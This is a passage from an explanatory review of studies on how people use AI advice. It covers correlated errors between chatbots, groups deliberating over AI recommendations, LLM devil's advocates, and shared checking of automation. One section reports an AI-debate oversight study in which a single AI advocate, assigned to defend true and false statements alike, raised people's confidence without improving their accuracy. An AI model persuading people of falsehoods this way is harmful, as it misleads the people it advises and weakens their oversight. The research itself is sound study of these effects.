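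*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap using data from that trial. GPT-4o's list shared at least three diagnoses with the doctor's in 8.3% of cases when the model was not given the doctor's list, and in 79.4% when it was.

The researchers then tested eight models, in 21 configurations, on 61 published cases. Including reasoning from a supposed doctor who had missed the correct diagnosis lowered the rate at which the models listed that diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell. Expert reasoning raised the average rate by 20.4 points, partly because the expert's list contained the right answer and the models could repeat it.

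Telling the three models tested this way that the doctor was unsure recovered the accuracy lost to bad reasoning and kept the benefit of good reasoning. A worker could tell a colleague "I'm not sure about this figure", but the experiment had no human advisers.

Human advisers may defer more to a person than to an AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists checked first readings of breast images by either an AI or another radiologist. The researchers told them the source in some cases and hid it in others. The odds that they would overturn a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. The AI's mistakes may instead have been easier to spot. That would fit Lu and colleagues' finding that labelling an opinion as a person's or an AI's made no significant difference. But if the radiologists did trust human readings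 more, a worker has another reason not to present the chatbot's figure as their own.

### Asking the same AI again, or a similar one

A colleague who types the question into the same chatbot may get the same mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which students in a graduate computer science class had collected by asking each question 50 times. On difficult science questions, at least 40 of the full-sized model's 50 answers matched in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the repeated answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and current ones would get far more of these questions right, but a repeated answer still mainly shows that a model is consistent.

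A different chatbot is a better check, but it often makes the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied cases where two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

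Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The mistakes that more accurate chatbots still make may be more alike, so a second chatbot would catch a smaller share of them.

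Some of this overlap arises because almost any model is prone to certain wrong answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this by checking how often other models gave the same wrong answer. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, pairs of models still shared more errors than expected. The most similar pairs averaged 0.17 and the least similar 0.09, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Tieman and Markou measured similarity by how much space a file-compression program saved by storing two models' text together, after adjusting for how often each character appeared.

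Pairs of models whose answers to open-ended questions meant much the same thing shared about as many errors (0.141) as pairs whose answers differed most (0.139). A user therefore cannot find an independent second chatbot just by looking for one that expresses different ideas. The adjustment for tempting answers helps explain why models fail together, but a shared mistake misleads the user whatever its cause. A colleague may also choose the same tempting answer.

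### Panels of AI advisers

Several AIs can still help if their mistakes differ enough. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran experiments with 348 people. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater wanted to see their partner again. In the main experiment, 260 of them made a first prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then made a final prediction. The AIs were decision trees, a simple kind of statistical model, and each was right in 70% of cases. GPT-4o wrote explanations for their predictions.

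Three AIs helped more than one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for income, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% for dating. The difference for reoffending was not significant. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

If the AIs' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. The participants fell well short of this. One likely reason is that all the decision trees for a task had learned from the same 500 cases. Fatigue may be another, because participants with five AIs had to read 250 explanations. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit from using five AIs.

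Agreement among the AIs strongly affected how people used them. The next table covers the panels of three and includes only cases where the participant's first prediction differed from the majority's.

| | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong | Switched to the majority when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Income, all three agreed | 21% | 90% |
| Income, one dissented | 60% | 46% |
| Reoffending, all three agreed | 42% | 54% |
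| Reoffending, one dissented | 75% | 31% |
| Dating, all three agreed | 32% | 59% |
| Dating, one dissented | 65% | 37% |

When all three AIs agreed on a wrong answer, most people who had started with the correct one switched. If one AI dissented, people were much more likely to keep their correct answer, but also more likely to reject a correct majority. The researchers did not control when the AIs agreed, and unanimous panels were more accurate than divided ones, so it was partly sensible to follow unanimous panels more often.

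When one of five AIs disagreed with the rest, people followed the majority less on two of the three tasks, but the advice still improved their accuracy on all three. When the AIs split three to two, the advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. Close splits mostly made people less confident without helping them decide which AIs to believe.

The researchers also gave 88 of the participants a panel of three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational style. These human features made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance, so such a panel seems to work much like any other panel of AIs.

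### When one AI confirms a mistake

Agreement can also prevent someone from correcting a wrong answer. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked from 16 AI systems. On some questions, the teams agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs, with explanations and confidence scores, before giving a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%.

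Teams usually took correct advice when their first answer was wrong, and failed to do so in only 3.9% of cases. But when one AI confirmed the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams rejected the correct advice 64.5% of the time. Teams also abandoned a right answer after advice from two AIs in 1.7% of cases overall, but in more than 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer.

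The researchers attribute the 64.5% to confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but this may be too harsh on the players. If a team and an AI separately reach the same answer to an open-ended question, the answer is probably right, and keeping it is often sensible. The 64.5% includes only cases where the confirmed answer was wrong. To tell whether teams were too stubborn, one would also need to count the cases where they kept a confirmed answer despite a dissenting AI and were right.

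Someone who consults a second chatbot before a colleague may count the chatbots' answers as two independent votes, even though the chatbots tend to share mistakes. If both say that two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and the colleague says "about half", the colleague appears to be outvoted.

### A person compared with a second AI

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* also compared a human second opinion with an AI one. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60, while people's errors correlated with a model's at 0.41. Someone who could always tell which adviser to believe would have been right on 78% to 79% of questions with a model and people as advisers, and on 75% with the two models.

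The people were slightly less accurate than Sonnet overall, so their advantage came from making different mistakes. That advantage was hard to use. The researchers tried many automatic rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, and even the rules that did best on the test questions averaged 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sources. The human answers came from panels of three, so a single colleague may add less.

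The researchers deliberately chose questions that were difficult for models. On easier questions, a second AI may be a more efficient check than a person, even if its errors overlap more with the first AI's. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. A second chatbot is equally accurate, and its errors have a correlation of 0.60 with the first's. A colleague gets 70 right, including 4 of the 10 that the first chatbot gets wrong. The second chatbot and the colleague would each catch about 4 of the first chatbot's errors, but the second chatbot would disagree with the first on only about 7 questions, while the colleague would disagree on 28.

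| | Second chatbot | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Errors contradicted, out of 10 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Right answers contradicted, out of 90 | 3.6 | 24 |
| Look-ups needed to settle every dispute | 7.2 | 28 |

The two advisers catch about the same number of errors, but the colleague causes almost four times as many look-ups. In this example, the worker would do better to start with a second chatbot and save the colleague for questions the colleague is likely to know more about.

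An adviser who makes different mistakes from the AI is also of little use if they are rarely right. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared two specially trained models with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 pitches from management. The experts were right on 39% of the pitches that the AI got wrong and 43% of those it got right, so the errors were nearly independent. But the AI was right on 63% of all the pitches and the experts on 42%. Someone who always sided with the experts would have corrected 13 of the AI's wrong answers and rejected 32 of its right ones.

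### What a colleague can add

Some evidence suggests that knowing a subject helps people judge AI answers. Gor and colleagues reviewed recordings of the tournament to see why teams changed their answers. When players relied on their own knowledge, the final answer was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 52.3% when they relied on the AIs' confidence scores. However, these were experienced quiz players working with familiar material, and they may have used their own knowledge mostly on easier questions.

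A colleague may also have the advantage of knowing local facts, such as that the firm lost its largest Brazilian customer last week. A chatbot cannot take this into account unless someone tells it or gives it access to the firm's records. None of the experiments above gave a human adviser a relevant fact and withheld it from the AI, so they do not show how much this knowledge improves decisions. The advantage should shrink as firms connect chatbots to their own files.

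A colleague may have a stake in the outcome too. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), money at stake made people more likely to answer correctly when they had AI advice, and much less likely to request it. But they were deciding for themselves, and advisers may respond differently. Someone who will have to work with the sales plan has a reason to check it carefully, but a manager who would get more staff if the Brazilian market looked larger might not want to question the chatbot's figure.

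Knowing the worker might also help. A colleague who has seen the worker rush before deadlines could ask where a figure came from, even if it looks plausible. But familiarity might also make the colleague trust the worker too much or avoid an awkward disagreement. These experiments did not test these effects. Another chatbot that did the division would correct the Brazil figure just as well as someone with inside knowledge.

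## Discussing AI advice in pairs and groups

When the worker and the colleague talk about the chatbot's answer before the worker decides, each can change the other's mind. Two experiments have compared groups with individuals who had the same AI advice. The groups followed more of the AI's mistakes than the individuals did in one experiment, but resisted them better in the other.

### What discussion can add and how it can fail

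Talking lets people exchange reasons and combine what each of them knows. The worker may know that the firm plans to hire in Argentina, and the colleague may know that a Brazilian distributor is about to close. The plan will account for both facts only if each person mentions theirs. Someone explaining a figure aloud may also notice a mistake before the listener does.

Social pressure works against these benefits. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people comparing the lengths of lines repeated a unanimous group's wrong answer about a third of the time, even though the right answer was obvious. They did so far less often when one other person disagreed with the group. People conform partly because they treat agreement as evidence, which is often sensible, and partly because they don't want to stand out. Psychologists call it *groupthink* when a group wants agreement so much that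 it stops examining alternatives.

If everyone has read an AI's answer before the discussion, the group may never move far from it, an effect known as *anchoring*. People who can't agree may also let the AI decide. A unanimous panel of AIs can add to the pressure to agree with them, as in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiments.

Research on groups without AI does not show whether working together usually helps or hurts. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which groups beat even their best member, and others in which working together made performance worse.

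### Groups that followed the AI more

Chiang and colleagues asked 326 people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years. Each participant saw a short profile of the defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool that several American states have used. Ninety-three people decided alone. The other 233 formed 92 groups of two or three, whose members talked in an anonymous chat room and had to agree on an answer. Everyone practised on eight cases with feedback and then judged six more, with a bonus for each correct answer.

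| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | 60% | 73% |
| Over-reliance | 53% | 68% |
| Under-reliance | 37% | 24% |
| Decision accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The differences in reliance are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy is not (p = 0.45). COMPAS was right on 56.7% of the cases in the pool, so the groups did about as well as they would have by copying it without discussion.

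Discussion here had the same effect as a colleague who mostly reassures the decision-maker. It raised over-reliance by 15 points and lowered under-reliance by 13. By the break-even rule, those shifts improve accuracy only if the AI is right more than 15/(15 + 13), or 54%, of the time, and COMPAS was barely more accurate than that. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same shifts would raise accuracy by about 10 points. The groups' deference is therefore a problem mainly when the AI is often wrong or when following its mistakes does much more harm than rejecting its good advice.

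The chat logs offer some evidence of how the deference arose. Many groups opened by stating the AI's prediction or saying whether they agreed with it, and some used it as a tiebreaker. In one group, a member thought a man who had stolen a car might reoffend, and another thought he would not. A third suggested they "just go with the machine" because they couldn't agree, and the first agreed to go along with the others.

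Tie-breaking of this kind could explain the whole increase in reliance. Suppose each member of a pair would follow a wrong recommendation 53% of the time, as the individuals did, and the two form their views independently. Both would accept it in 28% of cases, both would reject it in 22%, and they would disagree in the other 50%. If pairs followed the AI in half of these disagreements, they would follow it 53% of the time overall, the same as individuals. To reach the 68% that groups showed, they would have to follow it in about 80% of them. The same calculation for correct recommendations gives 78%, and for groups of three both figures are a little above 70%. So group members may have trusted the AI no more than individuals did, and only deferred to it when they disagreed with each other. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Chiang and colleagues did not count how often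 this happened and real opinions are not fully independent.

Groups could also reject the AI firmly. In another chat, a member wrote that the case could go either way and that the machine predicted reoffending. A second member objected that this was only the defendant's second offence and that the first was as a juvenile, and the group overruled the AI. The researchers suspect that groups defer when nobody has a strong view and reject the AI when one member does. The confidence ratings fit this idea. After rejecting a wrong recommendation, group members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals. Confidence did not differ significantly between groups and individuals in other situations.

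Compared with individuals, group members also gave the AI more of the credit for correct decisions and themselves less. They did not blame the AI more for wrong decisions.

### Whether the groups were fairer

Among defendants in the pool who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly predicted that 44% of Black defendants and 11% of White defendants would. Groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did, but their decisions were more equal on one measure, the share of defendants they judged correctly. Individuals were right about 48% of Black defendants and 62% of White defendants, while groups were right about 57% and 59%.

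The gap shrank from 14 points to 2, partly because groups did worse than individuals on White defendants. The gap was also the only one of seven fairness measures on which groups and individuals differed significantly. For example, groups were no more likely than individuals to make the same prediction for two defendants whose profiles differed only in race. The result justifies studying fairness in groups, but it is weak evidence that discussion makes decisions fairer.

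Mixing people with different views did not clearly help either. Chiang and colleagues used earlier answers to find 13 groups whose members disagreed about how a defendant's race or the seriousness of the charge affects the risk. These groups followed the AI 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups, but were not detectably more accurate. They also treated otherwise identical Black and White defendants less equally, tending to rate the Black defendant as the lower risk. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from only 13 such groups.

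### Groups that resisted the AI's mistakes

Natali, Marconi and colleagues reached a more favourable view of groups in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*. In their study, 46 master's students met in university rooms to solve 19 logic puzzles, such as finding the pair of numbers that did not belong with the others. The "AI" was a mock-up with answers and explanations prepared in advance. It was right on 13 puzzles (68%), including the first nine, which were meant to build trust before the mistakes began.

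Everyone gave a private answer before seeing the AI's. Twenty-two students then consulted the AI on their own. The rest worked in groups of four, some of which saw the AI's answer before their discussion and some after it.

| | Members' first answers, combined | After discussion without the AI | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | – | – | 69% |
| Groups that saw the AI's answer first | 58% | – | 79% |
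| Groups that talked first | 50% | 58% | 75% |

Groups also showed less automation bias, which Natali and colleagues measured as dropping a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one.

The paper describes only six groups, though its statistics imply seven. Neither kind of group was significantly more accurate than the AI alone. The groups scored about 8 points higher than the individuals, but that difference falls just short of statistical significance even if one treats every answer as independent. The true uncertainty is larger, because one good puzzle-solver could raise a group's score on all 19 puzzles.

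In the groups that talked first, discussion cut errors from 38 to 32, and the AI's advice, with another minute of discussion, cut them to 19. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that talking with peers still improves people's performance more than anything else. Some of the second drop may have come from the extra talking, but the experiment gives no reason to credit discussion with most of the improvement.

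### Talking before or after seeing the AI's answer

The groups that saw the AI's answer first finished 4 points ahead, but they had started 8 points ahead, so the groups that talked first improved slightly more. The AI-first groups also had two minutes to discuss the advice, whereas the others talked for one minute without it and had one minute left to consider it. Even if everything else had been equal, three or four groups on each side would have been too few to show which order works better.

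Groups that talked before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, but more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right. The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing an AI's verdicts behaved similarly. A group that has agreed on an answer may defend it as an individual would, and may find it harder to abandon because several people have to change their minds.

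Natali and colleagues favour showing the AI's answer after people have judged privately but before they discuss, so that they start with views of their own and have time to question the advice. This seems reasonable for puzzles when the AI is better than the group. With a weaker AI, the stubbornness of groups that talk first would be more useful.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Chiang and colleagues counted every case in which a group's answer matched the AI's mistake, even when the members would have made the same mistake without it. Natali and colleagues counted cases where people started with the right answer and then followed the AI into an error, so a group could do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

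The tasks also differed in whether someone who knows the answer can prove it to the others. A member who sees the rule behind a number puzzle can show that it fits, so one such member may be enough for the group to solve it. Nobody can prove that a particular defendant will reoffend, so people arguing in the chat room often had only their impressions to offer.

Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt!*, partially tested this by having 128 pairs plan trips in an online chat, choosing the fastest and cheapest of ten routes. Each person answered alone, the pair discussed their answers, an AI suggested a route, and the pair then agreed on a final choice. The AI was right on two of the three trips. Some pairs considered four constraints and others eight. Some had exact information about matters such as traffic and weather, while others had only ranges or probabilities. Each pair therefore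 appears in two rows of this table.

| | Individuals' first answers | Pairs' final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Four constraints | 76% | 79% |
| Eight constraints | 55% | 62% |
| Exact information | 87% | 91% |
| Ranges and probabilities | 45% | 51% |

Pairs improved significantly more with eight constraints than with four. Uncertainty did not significantly affect how much they improved, but people with exact information had few errors left to correct. Pairs with exact information removed 4 of 13 points of error (about 31%), while pairs with uncertain information removed 6 of 55 (about 11%). This fits the idea that discussion works better when one person can demonstrate the answer to another.

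The experiment cannot confirm that having a partner helped, because nobody used the AI alone. The improvement from first to final answers combines the effects of the AI and the partner, and a person working alone with the AI might have improved just as much.

It does show that uncertainty does not always lead people to follow an AI. Pairs with uncertain information chose the AI's route only 43% of the time, although it was right 67% of the time. They must have rejected at least a third of its correct recommendations, and their final answers were less accurate than the AI's. They had discussed their own answers before they saw the AI's advice, so they may have needed a tiebreaker less than the groups judging defendants did.

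The next table sets out the main differences between the three experiments.

| | Private answer before the AI's | Setting | Could someone prove the answer? | Comparison with people using the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | No | Anonymous chat | No | Groups followed more of the AI's errors |
| Natali and colleagues | Yes | In person | Yes | Groups switched to fewer of the AI's errors |
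| Salimzadeh and Gadiraju | Yes | Online chat | With exact information | None |

Private first answers probably matter, because a group can pool independent opinions only if its members have formed some. Meeting in person could help, because classmates around a table can point at a puzzle and see who is unsure. It could also hurt, because contradicting a classmate is more awkward than contradicting an animal avatar in a chat room. The two experiments with a solo comparison differ in all of these ways at once, so they cannot show which difference mattered. Demonstrating the answer has the best support, which comes from the trip-planning results.

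Members' ability is a poor predictor of how well a group will use AI. In Gor and colleagues' quiz tournament, middling teams best balanced the risk of accepting wrong advice against the risk of rejecting right advice. Some of the strongest players rejected too much of the AI's good advice, and some of the weakest accepted too much of the bad. The tournament had only nine teams, so the evidence is tentative, but it suggests that a firm's best analysts may not be its best judges of a chatbot's advice.

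### Voting instead of talking

Groups can also combine their members' opinions without discussion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both approaches with 507 people who judged arguments written by AI. The research concerns how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One proposal is for two AIs to argue opposite sides and a person to decide between them.

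Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a technology such as nuclear fusion or supersonic aircraft, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some then questioned the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for one of the statements. Others read a debate between two copies of the model, each defending one statement. Afterwards, everyone answered again.

The single advocate did not improve accuracy, which went from 51% to 49%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73. Because the researchers assigned the advocate to both true and false statements, someone who always believed it would have gained nothing on average. People could not tell when the advocate was defending a falsehood, but questioning it still made them surer. This does not mean that ordinary chatbot advice is useless. The two-sided debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. About 21% of its readers switched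 from the wrong statement to the right one, and 4% switched the other way.

In a further experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in online groups for three to ten minutes. A coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute, and group members did not have to agree.

| | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 52% | 56 |
| After reading the debate | 63% | 66 |
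| After discussing it | 62% | 71 |

Few people changed their answers after talking, with six switching to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. Participants still became more confident. This is a risk for a worker who uses a colleague's agreement to decide whether a figure needs further checking, because both may become surer of the figure without having learned anything about it.

To test voting, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three after the experiments. The members of each group had read the same debate but had not voted together. A simple majority vote was right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures were 46% before and 65% after.

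Most of this improvement came from the debate, since the same people's individual answers improved by 13 points. Voting then added to it, as the jury theorem predicts for voters who are right more often than not. The advantage of weighting by confidence was two groups out of 72, so it could easily be chance. But confidence was somewhat informative, since 74% of participants who rated theirs at 75 or more after the debate were right, compared with 61% of everyone in that analysis.

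These figures are weaker evidence for voting over discussion than they appear. They compare the accuracy of groups that voted (65%) with the accuracy of individuals after discussion (62%), and a vote taken after discussion might also have scored above 62%. Still, a group can collect its members' answers and confidence ratings in seconds, and it makes sense to do so before discussion makes everyone more confident.

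### When a correct minority gives way

A minority with the right answer can help a group only if it holds out long enough to persuade the others. The human discussions in the study changed too few answers to show whether minorities tended to give way. Carro and colleagues examined this in panels of AI judges instructed to start with true or false beliefs about each topic.

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who gave way |
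|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 26% | 18% |
| Seven copies of one model | 17% | 9% |
| Three judges from mixed models | 19% | 26% |
| Seven judges from mixed models | 11% | 28% |

In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, judges in the minority changed their answers much more often than judges in the majority. One likely reason is that copies of a model are about equally good at arguing, so the side with more judges produces more of the arguments that everyone reads. In panels of three, requiring agreement raised the share of minority judges who gave way from 25% to 54%, and under that requirement discussion lowered the panel's accuracy from 49% to 44%.

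Being outnumbered does not explain why correct minorities gave way more often than wrong ones, since it would put equal pressure on both. Nor does lack of confidence, because the correct minority judges had been more confident than the wrong ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that the false statements were more persuasive, or that the judges with false beliefs held to their instructions more firmly. The second explanation would be specific to the experiment, with no obvious counterpart among people.

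The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, and discussion raised the accuracy of the seven-judge mixed panels from 58% to 64%. Different models may offer different reasons, so a judge that is wrong receives a new argument instead of a restatement of its own view. However, the judges in the mixed panels also had different demographic personas, and those panels were already more accurate before discussion. For panels of three, the difference between mixed and identical judges was not significant.

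Colleagues with the same training who have read the same chatbot answer may think almost alike. A lone doubter may then give way to the others, who are all repeating the chatbot's reasoning. Asking each person what they know apart from the chatbot's answer would make this repetition easier to notice.

### Assigning someone to disagree

Some groups guard against false agreement by appointing a *devil's advocate*, a member who argues against the favoured option whatever they believe. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, cite studies in which this practice led groups to re-examine their assumptions and make better decisions. They also note that people argue less convincingly for a view they don't hold and may worry that the group will reject them for dissenting.

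Chiang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as a devil's advocate because a language model has no standing in the group to lose. They had 350 people in 120 groups predict reoffending with the help of a new AI model, deliberately trained on biased data. This time, everyone recorded a private prediction before seeing the AI's, and the group's majority decided after the discussion. Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, it opposed either the AI's prediction or the majority's initial view, and it either posted three short objections at the start or took part throughout. The interactive version replied only when a participant's analysis supported the position it had to oppose.

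Only the interactive advocate that opposed the AI significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.047). The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points for right-or-wrong answers. Since the researchers compared four designs with the control groups, one result just under the 0.05 threshold is weak evidence. Advocates that opposed the majority's view had no significant effect on how well groups used the AI.

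When an advocate opposes every prediction, its disagreement is no evidence that a particular prediction is wrong, unlike that of a colleague who dissents only when they have doubts. The advocate can help only through the content of its objections, which may lead people to examine the case again. This may be why replying to people's arguments worked better than posting objections at the start. A danger is that people may abandon correct AI advice just because the advocate disagrees with it, as participants in the film-review experiments often did when a stranger disagreed.

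Participants with the most effective advocate made the most accurate decisions but rated their own performance and their teamwork lowest. An employer who chose the design staff liked most would probably reject the one that worked best.

Other researchers have used language models to support junior members who disagree with senior ones. One junior participant in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) felt less isolated because the AI had also raised a different opinion. The AI's effect on decisions was subtle, and another participant doubted that it was worth the effort if the outcome would be the same.

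*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared two ways of helping a junior member who disagrees with the majority. In one, GPT-4o wrote its own counterarguments to the majority's view. In the other, the junior member could also send GPT-4o private messages, which it paraphrased and presented as its own. The first broadened the discussion and improved the atmosphere. The second protected the junior member's identity but often left participants feeling less safe to speak and less satisfied, perhaps because it is unpleasant to watch a group dismiss your idea when you can't defend it openly.

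An assigned dissenter can also focus on neglected facts. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups choose between job applicants, and a language model acting as devil's advocate identifies the current favourite and argues for a rival. Its instructions are to draw on what the person it is addressing knows about the applicants, invent nothing, and let the group judge which qualities matter. A human colleague could follow the same instructions without pretending to hold an opinion. If group members know different things about the applicants, this could bring out facts that nobody had mentioned because everyone seemed to agree.

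## Shared responsibility and the effort each checker makes

When the worker and the colleague both receive the chatbot's weekly market summary, each may leave some of the checking to the other, an effect called social loafing. Experiments with simulated flights, chemical plants and X-rays have measured how much a second checker adds when people share the job.

### Two-person crews in a flight simulator

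*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes two experiments with a simple flight simulator. Students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. An automated aid announced most of these events and told them which button to press. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

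In the first experiment, 80 students worked alone, half of them with the aid. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. It still helped overall: students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 events, compared with about 84 for those without it.

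The second experiment compared 48 people working alone with 48 two-person crews, all of whom had the aid. In each crew, the pilot handled the joystick and buttons, and the co-pilot did multiplication problems that stood in for other flight duties. Both were responsible for watching the instruments. Crews made about as many errors as people alone. The two groups together averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six. The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), reports the same result.

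The experiment was large enough to rule out the full benefit of a second person monitoring independently. If crew members had spotted unannounced events independently, the overall average of 1.85 omission errors would have meant about 2.6 for people alone and 1.1 for crews, a gap of 1.5. Given how much the scores varied, a gap had to be about 0.7 or more to be statistically significant, so the experiment would probably have detected a gap of 1.5 but could have missed a small benefit. The results also don't explain why the second person helped so little. Nobody recorded how often each student looked at the gauges, and the co-pilots may have missed events because they were busy with their sums, not because they left the monitoring to the pilot. A companion study used real pilots, but it had no one-person crews for comparison.

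Skitka also tested three kinds of training. Students told they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones, and those told they must verify them followed 3.31. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference.

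None of the training reduced omission errors, probably because people have no occasion to check when the aid misses an event, as they do when it gives a wrong instruction. They would have to keep scanning the instruments when nothing seemed to need attention. Similarly, an office worker who has learned to verify every figure in a chatbot's summary may not look for a missing figure, because nothing prompts them to.

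### Checking less because someone else is checking

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin, measured how people checked an automated system in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). They had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. The system diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber 144 times, and participants could verify each diagnosis by opening two readings while also doing two other tasks. Some participants were solely responsible for the checks. Others believed that the person at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses, and that only the pair's combined result would count.

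| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112 (78%) |
| Each member of a pair | 85 (59%) |
| Pair combined | 125 (87%) |

People in pairs checked significantly less than people working alone. The pair's combined total was higher than one person's, but not significantly so (p = 0.18), and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person. Their figures are also consistent with loafing removing only about half of the benefit. Two people who each checked as often as a lone person, independently of each other, would have covered about 137 diagnoses between them, and the pairs achieved about half of that gain over one person. With probably only nine pairs, the experiment was too small to distinguish half the benefit from none.

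The gap widened over the session as people working alone checked slightly more and people in pairs checked slightly less. The pairs' advantage was clearest at the start and had almost vanished by the end, so a firm that tries shared checking for a day could overestimate its long-term value.

The automated system never failed in that experiment, so nobody could miss an error. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments that included failures. People who shared the monitoring and expected only the team to be judged found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined performance was no better than one person's. When partners expected individual feedback after the task, each checked and detected failures about as well as a person working alone, so together they did better than one person.

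### How much effort a pair can afford to lose

Suppose one person working alone catches 70% of the errors in a chatbot's drafts. Two people who each catch 70% independently will both miss 9% of the errors (0.3 × 0.3), so together they catch 91%. But if sharing the task lowers each person's rate to 45%, they will both miss 30.25% (0.55 × 0.55). Together they then catch 69.75%, slightly less than one person would catch alone.

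In general, let *q* be the share of errors that a lone checker catches and *r* the share that each member of a pair catches. The pair misses (1 − *r*)² and the lone checker misses 1 − *q*, so the pair does better only if

*r* > 1 − √(1 − *q*).

| Lone checker catches | Pair catches with no loss of effort | Break-even rate for each member | Relative fall that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
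| 50% | 75% | 29% | 41% |
| 70% | 91% | 45% | 35% |
| 90% | 99% | 68% | 24% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 90% | 9% |

The more errors a person catches when working alone, the smaller the drop in effort needed to cancel the benefit of a second checker. A 25% drop, like the one Cymek found in 2018, cancels it only if a lone checker catches at least 89% of errors. Either the people working alone in those experiments were about that good, or the members of a pair tended to catch the same errors.

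The second possibility raises the break-even rate because the formula assumes that the two people's misses are independent. If each person catches 50% of all errors, including 40% that both catch, the pair catches only 60%, compared with 75% under independence. Two reviewers who both check the totals and skip the footnotes can therefore catch less than the 70% a lone checker catches, even though each catches more than the 45% in the table.

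A firm should also count the second person's time. At the break-even rate, two people read the whole draft and together catch only as many errors as one person working alone. The firm could instead give each person sole responsibility for half of the draft. If each still catches 70% of the errors in their half, the firm catches 70% overall and each person reads half as much.

### Why people leave it to each other

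In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Lian Cheng (2005) models loafing as a rational choice. Each member of a team decides how carefully to look, and every member incurs a penalty if no one catches an error. The more likely a colleague is to catch the error, the less a person gains by looking, so everyone looks less carefully as the team grows.

Let *e* be the probability of an error, *B* the penalty, *m* the probability that any one member misses the error, and *c*(*m*) the cost of keeping *m* that low. With *n* members who all choose alike, each stops making more effort when

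*eBm*ⁿ⁻¹ = −*c*′(*m*).

The left side is what a person gains from a little more care, and the right side is what that care costs.

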